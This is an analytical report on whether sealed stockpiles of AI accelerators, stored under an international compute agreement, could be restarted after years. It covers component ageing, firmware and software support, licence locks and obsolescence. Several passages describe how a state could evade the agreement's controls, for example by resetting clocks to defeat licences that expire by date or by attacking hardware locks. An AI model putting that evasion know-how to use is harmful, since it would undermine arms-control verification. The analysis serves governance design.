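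A cell inside an unplugged server empties faster because it powers the clock. Energizer's test figures imply a capacity of about 237 milliamp-hours, and a current of one microamp uses 8.76 milliamp-hours a year. If the clock draws three microamps, the cell lasts roughly eight years after allowing for self-discharge. It may become too weak for the server sooner, since devices needing more than 2.0 volts can leave much of the capacity unused (Energizer, 2026). The server then loses the date and its settings and may stop during start-up until somebody intervenes, but the accelerators are unharmed. Technicians could write down the settings and remove the cell before storage, which would also prevent it from leaking onto the board.

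The batteries that carry a data centre through a power cut age much faster. ZVEI puts the storage life of lead-acid batteries at one to two years and of lithium-ion batteries at up to six, and recommends recharging them every twelve months. In an idle lead-acid battery, lead sulphate forms larger crystals that react less readily, so the battery stores less energy. A lithium-ion battery's protection circuit slowly drains it even when nothing is connected, and moisture that gets past an ageing seal can start reactions inside the cell.

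None of this stops an accelerator from working. A data centre can run without backup batteries if its operator accepts that a power cut will interrupt the work. A party in a hurry to train a model could take that risk and save its progress often. ZVEI advises buying ordinary replaceable batteries when they are needed instead of storing them. The same approach would suit a sealed stockpile, because stored batteries would require regular access for annual recharging, and charged lithium-ion packs are a fire hazard in a building that few people enter.

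Some storage drives and controllers use supercapacitors, which hold enough charge to finish writing data when the power fails. In storage, they harmlessly lose that charge within days or weeks. Their electrolyte also dries out and breaks down, but mostly under heat and voltage, so a discharged supercapacitor in a cool room should age slowly. If one fails, the drive may lose its protection against power cuts or run below full speed, and the owner can replace it.

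### Capacitors

Capacitors smooth the voltage that reaches a chip. Aluminium electrolytic capacitors with a liquid electrolyte are the type most vulnerable in storage. Their insulation is a very thin layer of oxide on aluminium foil. Server power supplies typically contain large ones, while the circuits close to an accelerator mostly use polymer and ceramic capacitors. Passive Components rates the liquid type as highly sensitive to long storage and ceramics as moderately sensitive.

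Without voltage, the oxide layer deteriorates. According to ZVEI, ions from the electrolyte move into the oxide and create electrical defects. The electrolyte can also reach small areas of foil that it did not cover during manufacture, where the oxide never formed properly. When the voltage returns, more current than normal leaks through these weak places. This current also drives a chemical reaction that rebuilds the oxide, and the leakage falls back to a low level after several hours.

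If a technician applies full voltage to a badly deteriorated capacitor, the leakage current can, within minutes, heat the liquid inside until it turns to gas and bursts the safety vent. To prevent this, the technician can re-form the capacitor by raising the voltage gradually through a resistor that limits the current. A 10,000-ohm resistor, for example, limits the current from a 400-volt supply to 40 milliamps. The technician holds each voltage until the leakage drops and then raises it again. Re-forming cannot restore liquid that has escaped through the rubber seal, so a capacitor that has partly dried out needs replacing.

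ZVEI recommends storing these capacitors for no more than three years without measuring the leakage and re-forming them, unless the manufacturer advises otherwise. This is a cautious maintenance limit, not a prediction that they will fail in the fourth year. It favours removing the power supplies from the servers, because staff could then energise them on a bench every few years while the accelerators stayed under seal in another building. If the servers stay intact in a sealed hall, staff would have to either open the racks or restore electricity to a room that inspectors are supposed to keep unpowered.

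Polymer capacitors use a conductive solid instead of a liquid, so they cannot dry out in the same way. Moisture and oxygen can still degrade the polymer, and leakage may rise after damp storage. The dry bags that protect an accelerator package would protect these capacitors too. According to ZVEI, solid tantalum capacitors, another common type, have no known shelf-life limit, and ZVEI expects them to last more than 40 years when used correctly.

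Many ceramic capacitors lose capacitance with age, whether or not they are in use, as the crystals in the ceramic settle into a more stable arrangement. The loss is roughly proportional to the logarithm of time. If a capacitor loses 2% for each tenfold increase in age, one that is six weeks old when it goes into storage loses about another 4% over ten years, and one that is three years old loses about another 1%. Designers normally allow for this. Heating the part above about 120°C reverses the loss, but a working accelerator wouldn't need this treatment.

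A failed capacitor can stop an accelerator from starting, and in a bad case a short circuit can burn the board. But capacitors are cheap, and a workshop with the right equipment can often solder in a new one. A failed power supply is even easier to deal with, because a server can have more of them than it needs. According to NVIDIA's *DGX H100 Service Manual*, the company's server with eight H100s has six power supplies and runs at full capacity on four. NVIDIA's manual for the newer DGX B300 (2025) lists twelve supplies, of which six are enough.

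### Thermal paste, fans and liquid cooling

A layer of thermal paste or a similar material carries heat from the accelerator to a metal heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate. Paste is usually an oil or silicone fluid filled with fine particles. During operation, repeated heating and cooling squeezes it out from between the surfaces. That stops in storage, but the fluid can still slowly separate or evaporate and leave a stiffer layer. ZVEI warns that cured adhesives also become brittle and lose their grip. If the layer then cracks when someone moves the server, the chip runs hot, slows down and eventually shuts itself off. A technician can remove the heat sink, clean both surfaces and apply new paste, but this is slow across thousands of accelerators, and prying off a stuck heat sink could crack an otherwise sound chip package.

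Fan bearings are lubricated with oil or grease. When a fan stands still for years, the oil can seep out of the grease, and what remains may be too stiff for the fan to start. Manufacturers normally rate fans by running hours, which are little help in predicting damage from storage. A server with too few working fans overheats quickly, so NVIDIA recommends fitting a replacement fan module within 30 seconds of removing the old one when the machine is on. Each module in the DGX H100 holds two fans, and if either fails, the technician replaces both without soldering or disturbing the accelerators.

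Liquid cooling needs more preparation. Pumps push a coolant, typically water with glycol and corrosion inhibitors, through hoses and metal plates with very narrow channels. Rubber seals slowly take on their compressed shape, so they may no longer press hard enough to stop a leak. The sliding faces of a pump's shaft seal can also stick together when the pump is idle for a long time, then tear when it restarts. Uninstalled rubber seals commonly have rated shelf lives of about five to fifteen years, depending on the material, but a seal compressed in old coolant may not last as long.

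Leaving coolant in the loop can lead to corrosion and microbial growth. The inhibitors gradually break down while oxygen seeps in through the hoses, and the coolant starts to corrode the metal, especially where copper touches aluminium or steel. Coolant that is about a quarter glycol suppresses most microbes, but a more dilute mixture can feed them. Microbial films may block the narrow channels when the pumps restart. Half-draining the loop can be worse than leaving it full, because wet metal is then exposed to air. The safest procedure is to drain and flush the loop, dry it thoroughly and fill it with nitrogen.

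Most of this damage can be fixed by replacing parts, since the cold plates come off separately. Lenovo's *Remove the H100 GPU baseboard* describes removing the front and rear plates before lifting out the board. The serious risk is a leak that drips onto powered accelerators after a restart, or onto accelerators in a sealed hall that nobody has inspected for a year. The failure of a cheap seal can then destroy an expensive chip, which is the best reason to drain every loop before sealing a hall.

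### How many servers would restart

If a server needs n parts and the failure of any one stops it, the chance that it survives storage is the product of the parts' survival rates:

S = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

This holds when the parts fail independently. The table applies it to an air-cooled server with eight accelerators after ten years of storage without maintenance. According to NVIDIA's manual, the server needs four of its six power supplies. All the survival rates and the number of fan modules are assumptions chosen for illustration.

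| Part | Number needed | Assumed survival of each | Chance that enough survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, including HBM | 8 of 8 | 98% | 85% |
| Main board with processors and ordinary memory | 1 of 1 | 95% | 95% |
| Power supplies | 4 of 6 | 80% | 90% |
| Fan modules | 10 of 10 | 97% | 74% |
| Coin cell | 1 of 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Whole server | | | 27% |

Only about a quarter of the servers would start without repairs, even though 98% of the accelerators still worked. Fitting working new power supplies, fans and coin cells would raise the share to 81%. NVIDIA lists all three as parts that customers can replace themselves. Accelerators are not on that list because of how NVIDIA organises repairs, so their absence does not mean that they cannot be moved.

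Dell's service instructions, for instance, show how to take a single failed H100 out of a tray of eight. The holder is therefore much better off than the 81% implies, because one failed accelerator need not leave seven good ones unused. In a stockpile of 1,000 servers, about 160 of the 8,000 accelerators would have failed. The remaining 7,840 could fill 980 servers, provided that the holder replaced about 30 failed main boards. If only 83% of accelerators survived, the pessimistic figure from the dormancy calculation for Meta's cluster, the chance that all eight in a server work would be just 23%, but the survivors could still fill 830 servers.

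Real failures would probably not be independent. A damp corner of the warehouse or a bad batch of capacitors would concentrate them in particular servers, so more of the other servers would survive intact than the formula predicts. A holder could find the bad servers quickly. NVIDIA's recommended stress test covers the accelerators, processors, memory and storage drives in about 20 minutes, and a holder with enough electricity could test many servers at once. But a short test would miss joints that crack only after weeks of heating and cooling, so some accelerators would pass and then fail during a training run.

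Most failures that permanently shrink a stockpile happen inside the package: a dead logic die, a broken connection with no spare, or HBM with more bad rows and channels than the hardware can replace. A coolant leak or an electrical fault can also destroy a package from outside. A skilled technician can usually repair an accelerator board with a faulty capacitor. Replacing batteries, power supplies, fans, pumps, seals and thermal paste takes only labour and spare parts, however many of them fail.

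Spare parts are cheap only while they are still in production. Fans and power supplies often fit only one family of servers, and NVIDIA requires all the power supplies in a DGX H100 to come from the same manufacturer. After ten years, manufacturers might no longer make these parts, and a party without spares would have to adapt other equipment or commission new parts. A party that expected to break out could avoid that delay by buying the parts early and keeping them outside the sealed storage. Since MIRI's draft agreement covers such equipment as well as chips, inspectors would have grounds to ask why anyone was collecting it for servers that are supposed to stay off.

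## Firmware and software for accelerators stored for years

A repaired server can't run workloads until several layers of software have loaded in the right order. The lowest layers are firmware, which the manufacturer stores inside a device to start and control it. The memory chips that hold firmware slowly lose their contents. The higher layers load from drives or a network, and the companies that write them eventually stop supporting old hardware. Either problem could leave physically sound accelerators idle.

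### From the power switch to a training run

When the power returns, the management controller starts first. This small computer on the server's main board has its own processor and firmware. It runs the fans, lets staff control the machine remotely and switches on the main processors. Those processors load the system firmware, the modern successor to the BIOS, from a flash memory chip. The system firmware prepares the memory, looks for attached devices and starts a loader program on one of the drives, which loads the operating system, usually Linux.

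Each accelerator also loads its own firmware, which NVIDIA calls the VBIOS, from a flash chip on its board. The operating system then loads the driver, the program that communicates directly with the accelerator. Developers usually use the driver through a computing library such as NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit, which contains a compiler and fast routines for jobs such as multiplying matrices. They describe and train models in an AI framework such as PyTorch, which runs on top of the library.

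An operator can copy the upper layers of the software stack from any working machine. Firmware is harder to restore because a device without working firmware may be unable to accept a new copy in the usual way.

### How flash memory loses its contents

Flash memory stores data as electrons trapped behind insulation in each cell. The trapped charge determines the voltage at which the cell conducts, and the device reads that voltage as data. Electrons slowly leak out even when the power is off. Each erase and rewrite forces electrons through the insulation and damages it a little, so heavily used cells leak faster. Heat also speeds up the leakage.

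Solid-state drives are the most vulnerable, because they usually store several bits in each cell. A three-bit cell must hold one of eight levels of charge, and a small leak can turn one level into the next. JEDEC, the body that sets most standards for memory chips, publishes the industry's requirements for these drives in *Solid-State Drive (SSD) Requirements and Endurance Test Method* (2022). Cox (2011), who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the standard, gives the limits from an earlier edition. Once a drive has been written to as much as its maker rates it for, it must keep its data without power for one year at 30°C if it is a consumer drive, or three months at 40°C if it is a data-centre drive.

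The data-centre limit of three months at 40°C is nearly the same as the consumer limit of a year at 30°C, because the test temperature is higher. Curtiss-Wright's *The Effects of Extended Temperatures on Flash Endurance and Data Retention* gives equivalent consumer limits of 500 hours at 52°C and 96 hours at 66°C. Together with the year at 30°C, these fit the Arrhenius formula with an activation energy of about 1.1 eV, at which three months at 40°C does as much damage as about a year at 30°C. A worn drive that only just met these limits would keep its data for about two years at 25°C, four years at 20°C and nine years at 15°C.

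Cox's figures caused some alarm in 2015. *How safe is your SSD-stored data?* (Bushell-Embling, 2015) reported that some drives could lose data within days in a hot enough room. *The Truth About SSD Data Retention* (Vättö, 2015) found such reports mostly false, and JEDEC attributed the attention to "an erroneous understanding of the retention data". The limits are minimum retention times for worn-out drives, and a lightly used drive should keep its data much longer. In any case, the holder of a stockpile can erase and reload old drives or buy new ones.

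Firmware is stored on small chips that use a different kind of flash, called NOR. These chips typically store one bit per cell, and a manufacturer or operator might rewrite them only a few times. According to Micron's *NOR Flash Endurance and Data Retention*, the data retention test for qualifying chips without prior wear lasts 1,000 hours at 125°C or more, with no failures allowed among 77 devices from each of three production lots. By the Arrhenius formula, that is equivalent to about 107 years at 25°C if the activation energy is 0.7 eV, but only 15 years if it is 0.5 eV. Microchip's *DC Characteristics*, the specification for one of its flash chips, lists data retention of at least 20 years.

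Firmware should therefore survive ten years in a cool store, though the margin is much thinner at twenty or thirty. A holder could widen this margin by rewriting the same firmware just before sealing the servers, which would replace any charge lost during years of warm operation. If a chip lost its contents, a technician could clip a programming device onto it and write an archived copy, which would have to include any data specific to that board, such as its serial number. Doing this for thousands of boards would be tedious.

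### Signatures, fuses and clocks

A device may also reject firmware that its manufacturer has not signed. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file, and the device checks that signature with a matching public key before running the file. Changing a single bit of the file makes the check fail. To stop an attacker from substituting another key, manufacturers commonly record the public key, or a short fingerprint of it, in one-time fuses, which are structures on the die that a current permanently alters. Because the fuses don't store data as charge, they don't lose it over time as flash memory does.

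Signing prevents a holder from writing its own firmware, but an exact copy of the manufacturer's file normally remains valid however old it is. Some devices, however, also use fuses to record the oldest version they will accept, which stops attackers from reinstalling firmware with known flaws. An archive for such a device needs to contain that version or a newer one.

An expired certificate would probably not stop a stored server from starting. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular company, and it carries an expiry date. Start-up firmware generally ignores this date because a dead coin cell can reset the clock needed to check it. Microsoft's original certificates for Secure Boot, the system most servers use to check the program that loads the operating system, date from 2011 and began to expire in June 2026. Microsoft advised owners beforehand that machines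 with the old certificates would still start, but would miss later updates to their start-up software. Similarly, a server from storage would probably accept an archived loader, but it might reject a new one until a technician added the newer certificate or turned off Secure Boot.

A wrong clock is more likely to cause problems after the server has started, because encrypted network connections check dates. A server whose clock has reset to its factory date may fail to connect to the rest of the cluster. Staff can fix this by setting the clock.

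For NVIDIA's accelerators, the best-documented start-up failure comes from mismatched driver and firmware versions. NVIDIA's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026), the notes for a driver released in August 2026, warns that the driver will not initialise on some accelerators of the H100's generation if their firmware is too old. A party that took servers with such accelerators out of storage and installed the newest driver could not use them until it updated the firmware or went back to an older driver. The known issues in the notes include no failure caused by an expired certificate or a wrong date, but this is weak evidence that stored servers would avoid such failures, because the notes reflect problems in running data centres, where clocks are correct and few machines have been off for years. The parties could get better evidence in an afternoon by setting a spare server's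 clock ten years forward, restarting the server and running a short training job.

The same notes list other combinations that fail. The driver needs version 4.3 or later of NVIDIA's monitoring software. On one version of Red Hat's Linux, the program that manages the links between accelerators cannot start because a networking package lacks a component. A holder should save all the software that was working at shutdown, because the newest versions of each part may not work together.

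### When manufacturers drop old chips

When a manufacturer drops support for a chip, the chip itself is unchanged, but the manufacturer stops testing new software on it and, later, stops fixing the old software. NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* describes these stages. CUDA 13.0, released in mid-2025, can no longer build programs for the Volta generation of 2017 or the two before it, Pascal and Maxwell. Programs built with CUDA 12.9 or earlier still run on those chips with any driver that supports them. The last such driver branch is 580, and its support ends in June 2028, according to NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions*.

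Kepler, an older generation, went through the same process earlier. Its last driver branch was 470, and toolkit support continued through the CUDA 11 series, according to release notes quoted in the NVIDIA forum thread *Tesla K80 and discontinued driver support for Kepler*.

| Generation | Example and launch year | Last driver branch | Last toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler | K80, 2014 | 470 | CUDA 11 series |
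| Maxwell | M40, 2015 | 580 | CUDA 12.9 |
| Pascal | P100, 2016 | 580 | CUDA 12.9 |
| Volta | V100, 2017 | 580 | CUDA 12.9 |
| Ampere | A100, 2020 | Still supported | Still supported |
| Hopper | H100, 2022 | Still supported | Still supported |

NVIDIA's August 2026 driver supports both the A100 and the H100, and its *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1*, current in October, announces no plan to drop either one. The older V100 got about eight years of new toolkits and eleven of driver support. If NVIDIA follows the same schedule for the newer accelerators, the A100 would stop getting new toolkits around 2028 and driver support around 2031, and the H100 would follow two years later. NVIDIA has not committed to those dates.

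AI frameworks depend on lower-level libraries, which can drop support for old chips. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that one of NVIDIA's neural network libraries had dropped Volta, and that keeping Volta would have prevented PyTorch from updating the library. The developers removed Volta support from one build of PyTorch but kept it in an older one. That older build was still available in the following release, in 2026, according to PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*. The V100, a Volta chip launched nine years earlier, could therefore still run a current version of the most widely used AI framework.

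### Running on archived software

A government with a sealed stockpile may not care when NVIDIA's support ends. Before the shutdown, it can copy the firmware, operating system, driver, toolkit, framework and its own training code, and check on a spare server that the copies work. Tape, or drives that somebody regularly powers and checks, would preserve the copies better than an unpowered solid-state drive. With that archive, an H100 that still worked in 2040 could probably train any model it could have trained in 2027, so the end of vendor support doesn't give a date after which a stockpile is harmless.

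An archive of old software preserves its faults. CUDA 12.6 Update 2 introduced a fault that could make one matrix-multiplication method return wrong results on H100-class chips, and NVIDIA fixed it about two years later in CUDA 13.4 Update 1. The fault affects only certain matrix sizes and ways of splitting the work, but wrong results can spoil a training run without stopping it. An archive made during those two years would contain the fault. NVIDIA published a workaround before the fix, which the archive's owner could still apply after reading the later notes. Faults discovered only after NVIDIA stops supporting the H100 would be harder to deal with.

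New models may also need libraries that the archive lacks, or number formats that the old chips cannot process at full speed. This matters most to a party that wants to run someone else's recent model. A party training its own model can design it around the hardware and software it has. Programmers can often rewrite a new method for an old toolkit, though this might take weeks or months, depending on how much has changed.

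Archived software also keeps its unpatched security flaws, which would be public by the time the software was ten years old. A cluster with no outside connections is at less risk from them than a commercial data centre, but a rival intelligence service might still get in through an employee or a smuggled drive. A party in a hurry would probably accept the risk of theft or sabotage.

The loss of skilled staff could be more serious. Training across thousands of accelerators takes people who know how to find a slow link or recover from a crash, and much of that knowledge isn't in any manual. If every H100 in a country went into storage, the people who ran them would move to other work. But operators of permitted-use chips would keep their skills and much of the software up to date, and after a breakout a government could use those operators and their software to run the stockpiled chips. The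 operators would have less practice at very large training runs, which the agreement forbids.

### What newer software adds to an old chip

Better software can make a chip faster without changing the hardware. According to *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), the research firm Alpine Macro claims that software can raise the performance of NVIDIA's A100 to two or three times its initial level. The chip was five years old at the time, so this would be an average gain of roughly 15 to 25% a year. Alpine Macro made the claim in an investment note arguing that old chips hold their value, and Ma doesn't say which tasks the analysts compared, so the figure should not be read as a general rate for training.

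If the claim is roughly right, a party that froze its software when the A100 was new would get only a third to a half of the performance available five years later. A party that sealed the same chips in 2027 would lose much less, because its archive would already include seven years of improvements. Further gains are also limited. At half their peak speed, as MIRI assumes, 1,600 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and even perfect software could only halve that time unless it also reduced the number of operations needed.

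These gains could make a sealed stockpile more powerful while it is in storage. If permitted-use H100s keep running elsewhere, their operators have strong reason to improve the software. The stockpile's holder could leave the seals intact until the day of breakout and then load the newer version, after updating the firmware if necessary. The stockpile's useful capacity would fall only if the hardware aged faster than the software improved.

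### Licences that expire

Since losing software support won't by itself disable a stockpile, some researchers have proposed chips that need regular permission to work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, in which cryptography inside an accelerator stops it from working without a valid licence. A regulator could sign a licence for one specific chip and a fixed amount of computation. The chip would check the signature, count its operations and stop when it reached the limit. It would need no internet connection, because an inspector could deliver the next licence on a drive.

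*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such licences in its design for a "pause button" on large training runs, but acknowledges that not all mechanisms that require hardware changes are ready for use. O'Gara and colleagues also treat offline licensing as a future option. No accelerator now in use is publicly known to need such a licence to compute. It might be possible to add this requirement to existing chips through firmware, since O'Gara and colleagues note that some of the mechanisms they cover could build on features such as Secure Boot. If the firmware has to be signed, the manufacturer would need to cooperate.

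A licence that expires on a set date depends on a clock, and a chip without power has none of its own. The holder could replace the server's coin cell and set the server's clock back. A licence that expires after a set number of operations avoids this problem, but it doesn't run down while the chip is off. The parties would therefore have to use up or cancel every licence before sealing the chips, so that no chip could restart without a new licence.

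Whoever holds the signing key could still restart the stockpile. If an American company or agency held it, the American government could order new licences for its own chips while China's stayed locked, and China would be unlikely to accept that. The parties could instead require signatures from both sides, but each could then block the other's legitimate use. A stockpile locked this way would also lose most of its value as a hedge, because the holder could not use it in the situation it kept the chips for.

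A state could also attack the lock. O'Gara and colleagues consider strong protection against tampering essential, potentially against attackers with a state's resources. Seals would keep the holder away from the stored chips, but it could practise on identical ones for years before breaking out. If it found a software method, it could unlock the whole stockpile almost at once. A method that required opening each package would be much slower and destroy some chips.

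## How fast a stored chip falls behind newer generations

Repairs and archived software can return a stored accelerator to roughly the speed it had when inspectors sealed it, but chipmakers may have released several faster generations by then. Technical obsolescence is the fall in a chip's speed relative to the newest chips while its own speed stays the same. The H100 was NVIDIA's fastest accelerator when it came out in 2022, but it had only 44% of the speed of the generation launched in 2024 and 25% of the speed of the 2026 generation.

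The second premise of the argument for storage is that newer chips reduce the stored ones to a small share of available computing capacity. This can happen because each new chip is faster or because factories make many of them. An agreement could stop improvements in speed while allowing mass production, or the reverse.

### Five generations side by side

The table covers NVIDIA's main data-centre accelerators from the V100 to Rubin, which NVIDIA lists as in full production. Speeds are in trillions of operations a second and are dense figures, which count only arithmetic the chip performs. Manufacturers often advertise a sparse figure, up to twice as high, for models in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip.

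| Chip | Launch | Dense 16-bit speed | Lowest precision | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16-bit | 16 or 32 | 0.9 | 300 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 4-bit, whole numbers only | 80 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 8-bit | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 4-bit | 192 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 4-bit | 288 | 19.2 | 1,800–2,300 |

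The V100 figures come from NVIDIA's data sheet (2019). Rubin's power range comes from the trade site Hashrate Index, which describes one setting for efficiency and another for speed. The B200 row is for the version in ordinary eight-chip servers; another version is about a tenth faster but draws a fifth more power. Published specifications also change. NVIDIA's *Tesla V100 Data Sheet* (2017) gave a speed of 120, which the company later raised to 125. In its January 2026 coverage of Rubin's announcement, Tom's Hardware gave the chip's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second, about 15% more than NVIDIA lists now.

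The next table shows each older chip's performance as a share of Rubin's. The V100 and A100 have no fast circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the table uses their 16-bit speed for 8-bit work. The ranges reflect Rubin's two power settings, assuming it reaches its listed speed in both.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory bandwidth | 16-bit speed per watt | 8-bit speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
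| V100 | 3% | 0.7% | 5% | 19–24% | 4–5% |
| A100 | 8% | 2% | 11% | 35–45% | 8–10% |
| H100 | 25% | 11% | 17% | 64–81% | 29–37% |
| B200 | 56% | 26% | 42% | 101–129% | 46–59% |

An H100 has 11% to 81% of the newest chip's performance, depending on the measure. At 16 bits, Rubin does no more work per watt than the B200 did two years earlier, because power use has risen at least as fast as speed.

### Why the choice of measure matters

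Much of the spread comes from precision, the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and take up less memory. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Rubin's 8-bit speed, however, is 4.4 times its 16-bit speed. It can also train models with 4-bit numbers at 35,000 trillion operations a second. An H100 would have to do that work in 8-bit numbers, at about 6% of Rubin's speed. The A100 can multiply 4-bit whole numbers, but they are evenly spaced, so they poorly represent the very large and very small values that arise in training.

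This departure also complicates counting chips under an agreement. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerators sold since 2022, converts each chip into H100-equivalents by its dense 8-bit speed and notes that the choice of precision usually makes little difference. It makes a large difference for Rubin, which is worth four H100s at 16 bits and nearly nine at 8 bits. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for an unsupervised cluster would allow four Rubins at 16 bits but only one at 8 bits, so the treaty text would need to specify which precision counts.

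Memory bandwidth matters more for running a finished model than for training one. A model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is more than one H100 can hold. To serve a single user, the hardware must read all of those parameters for each token, a short piece of text, that it produces. Two H100s can read a combined 6.7 terabytes a second, so they can produce at most 48 tokens a second. One Rubin could hold the whole model and produce up to 137. A Rubin therefore replaces nearly six H100s on this task, compared with four when measured by 16-bit arithmetic speed. Serving many users at once makes better use of each read, so arithmetic speed becomes more important again.

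NVIDIA's own comparisons favour the new chip even more. The company projects that Rubin systems will train one very large model with a quarter as many accelerators as Blackwell, the generation of the B200, and produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt. NVIDIA sells these systems and chose the workloads, and the projected gains come partly from faster links and a better rack design. But independent estimates also suggest that comparing arithmetic speed alone understates how quickly old hardware falls behind at running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a finding that the world's capacity to run agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips.

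8-bit speed is probably the fairest single measure of a chip for a party that wants to train a forbidden model. Epoch AI understands that the major laboratories now widely train in 8-bit formats, and MIRI assumes the same in its calculations. An H100 has a ninth of the 8-bit speed of a Rubin. A party with a stockpile of A100s could still train in 16 bits, but training would take longer.

### Electricity and space

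An operator with a fixed electricity supply wants the most computing per megawatt. NVIDIA puts 40,000 Rubins in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its accelerators, or 1.4 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, the same site could run about 71,000 H100s, which would have 44% of the Rubins' total speed at 16 bits and 20% at 8 bits. Koopmanschap and Barten's lower figure of 1 kilowatt per H100 would raise those shares to 62% and 28%.

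For a commercial owner, old chips become impractical once the extra electricity they use would pay for new ones. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a Rubin uses about $1,750 of electricity a year. Matching its 8-bit speed takes about nine H100s, which use $8,800 a year. If a Rubin costs $50,000, the saving would take seven years to cover the purchase. Matching it with V100s takes 140 chips and $59,000 of electricity a year, so the saving would cover the purchase within a year. On these assumptions, the V100 is obsolete for heavy work even if it is free, while the H100 is still worth running where there is spare power.

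A government breaking out of an agreement would care much less about the electricity bill, which would be about $100 million a year for a hundred thousand H100s at that price. The 140 megawatts they would need could be the main obstacle. If the servers stayed in their original halls, the substation and cooling plant may still be there, but over ten years the owner might have given the grid connection to newer permitted-use chips or to a factory. Taking power back from newer chips to run H100s would reduce the government's total computing, so the stockpile would add nothing until the government found more power.

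Floor space is a smaller problem. One rack of 72 Rubins has the 8-bit speed of about 640 H100s, which fill 80 servers, or twenty racks at four servers each. A sealed hall already has those racks, but a holder that kept only the boards would need to find room for them. Training is also less efficient on the H100s because more chips have to exchange results over slower links, so nine H100s would usually do somewhat less useful work than the one Rubin they match on paper.

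### The pace of new generations

Epoch AI estimates that the speed of AI chips has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015. If each year's newest chip is g times as fast as the last, a stored chip's relative speed after t years is

R = 1 / gᵗ

If the speed of the fastest chips grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, a chip that was the fastest available when inspectors sealed it would have about 10% of the newest chip's speed after five years and 1% after ten. The 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's chips rose more slowly, by a factor of 32 between the V100 and Rubin, or 1.47 a year. At that rate, the sealed chip would have about 15% of the newest chip's speed after five years and 2% after ten.

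The shift to lower-precision number formats probably explains much of the difference between the two rates. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Future chips would then have to get faster through better designs and denser circuits, so the slower rate may better predict progress in the 2030s. In that case, chips put into storage in the late 2020s would fall behind more slowly than the V100 did.

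Energy efficiency improves more slowly than speed because each generation also draws more power. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the doubling time at two years. The organisation's 2026 overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which works out at only 29% a year. It also reports that the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, an improvement of 32% a year. If efficiency improves by 30% a year, a stored chip is 27% as efficient as the newest chip after five years and 7% as efficient after ten. If electricity limits the break-out party, a ten-year-old stockpile is several times more useful than its speed per chip suggests.

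Developers' habits seem to support a much shorter life. Epoch AI measured the time between the release of each leading chip from the V100 onward and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5. For all notable models, not only the largest, it was closer to two years. These figures fit the remark by Scher and colleagues that AI chips last only a few years, but they reflect the choices of companies that could buy something better. They don't establish that the older chips could no longer train a frontier model, least of all one from the year the chips went into storage.

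If a party cannot buy the newest chips, its stored chips should also be compared with the best chips it can buy. In its sales estimates, Epoch AI counts Huawei's Ascend 910C, on sale in 2024, as about 0.77 of an H100. For a Chinese holder limited to the 910C, a stored H100 from 2022 would have been the better chip. American export controls limited some buyers in this way, and an international agreement restricting chip sales could limit others.

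### From one chip to the whole stock

A breakout would use thousands of chips, so the stockpile's size relative to all other computing matters more than the speed of each chip. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to another Epoch AI analysis, the stock tripled during 2025.

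The computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, during the first rush after ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, Epoch AI reports. If the current rate holds and few chips retire, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Chips sold in the last two years would then make up 1 − 1/2.5², or 84%, of all the computing capacity ever sold.

Owners allowed only limited use of their accelerators would want to keep the most efficient ones running and seal the older ones. If they sealed everything more than two years old, the stockpile would initially hold only 16% of total capacity, before any obsolescence in storage. To seal a larger share, they would have to include newer chips.

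The stockpile's share of all computing capacity is

share = S / (S + A)

S is the capacity of the sealed stockpile, and A is the capacity of the active fleet, meaning all the accelerators still running. Both have to be in the same unit, such as H100-equivalents at 8 bits. Either faster chips or more chips will raise A, so the formula accounts for both.

The table starts with S and A equal and covers three cases. In the first, the active fleet doubles every year. In the second, production only replaces failed chips. In the third, production stops and the active fleet loses 9% of its capacity a year. That 9% is the fault rate in Meta's training cluster, and it probably overstates permanent losses. None of the cases includes losses in storage.

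| Years after sealing | Active fleet doubles yearly | Production only replaces failures | Production stops, fleet loses 9% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 11% | 50% | 57% |
| 5 | 3% | 50% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% | 72% |

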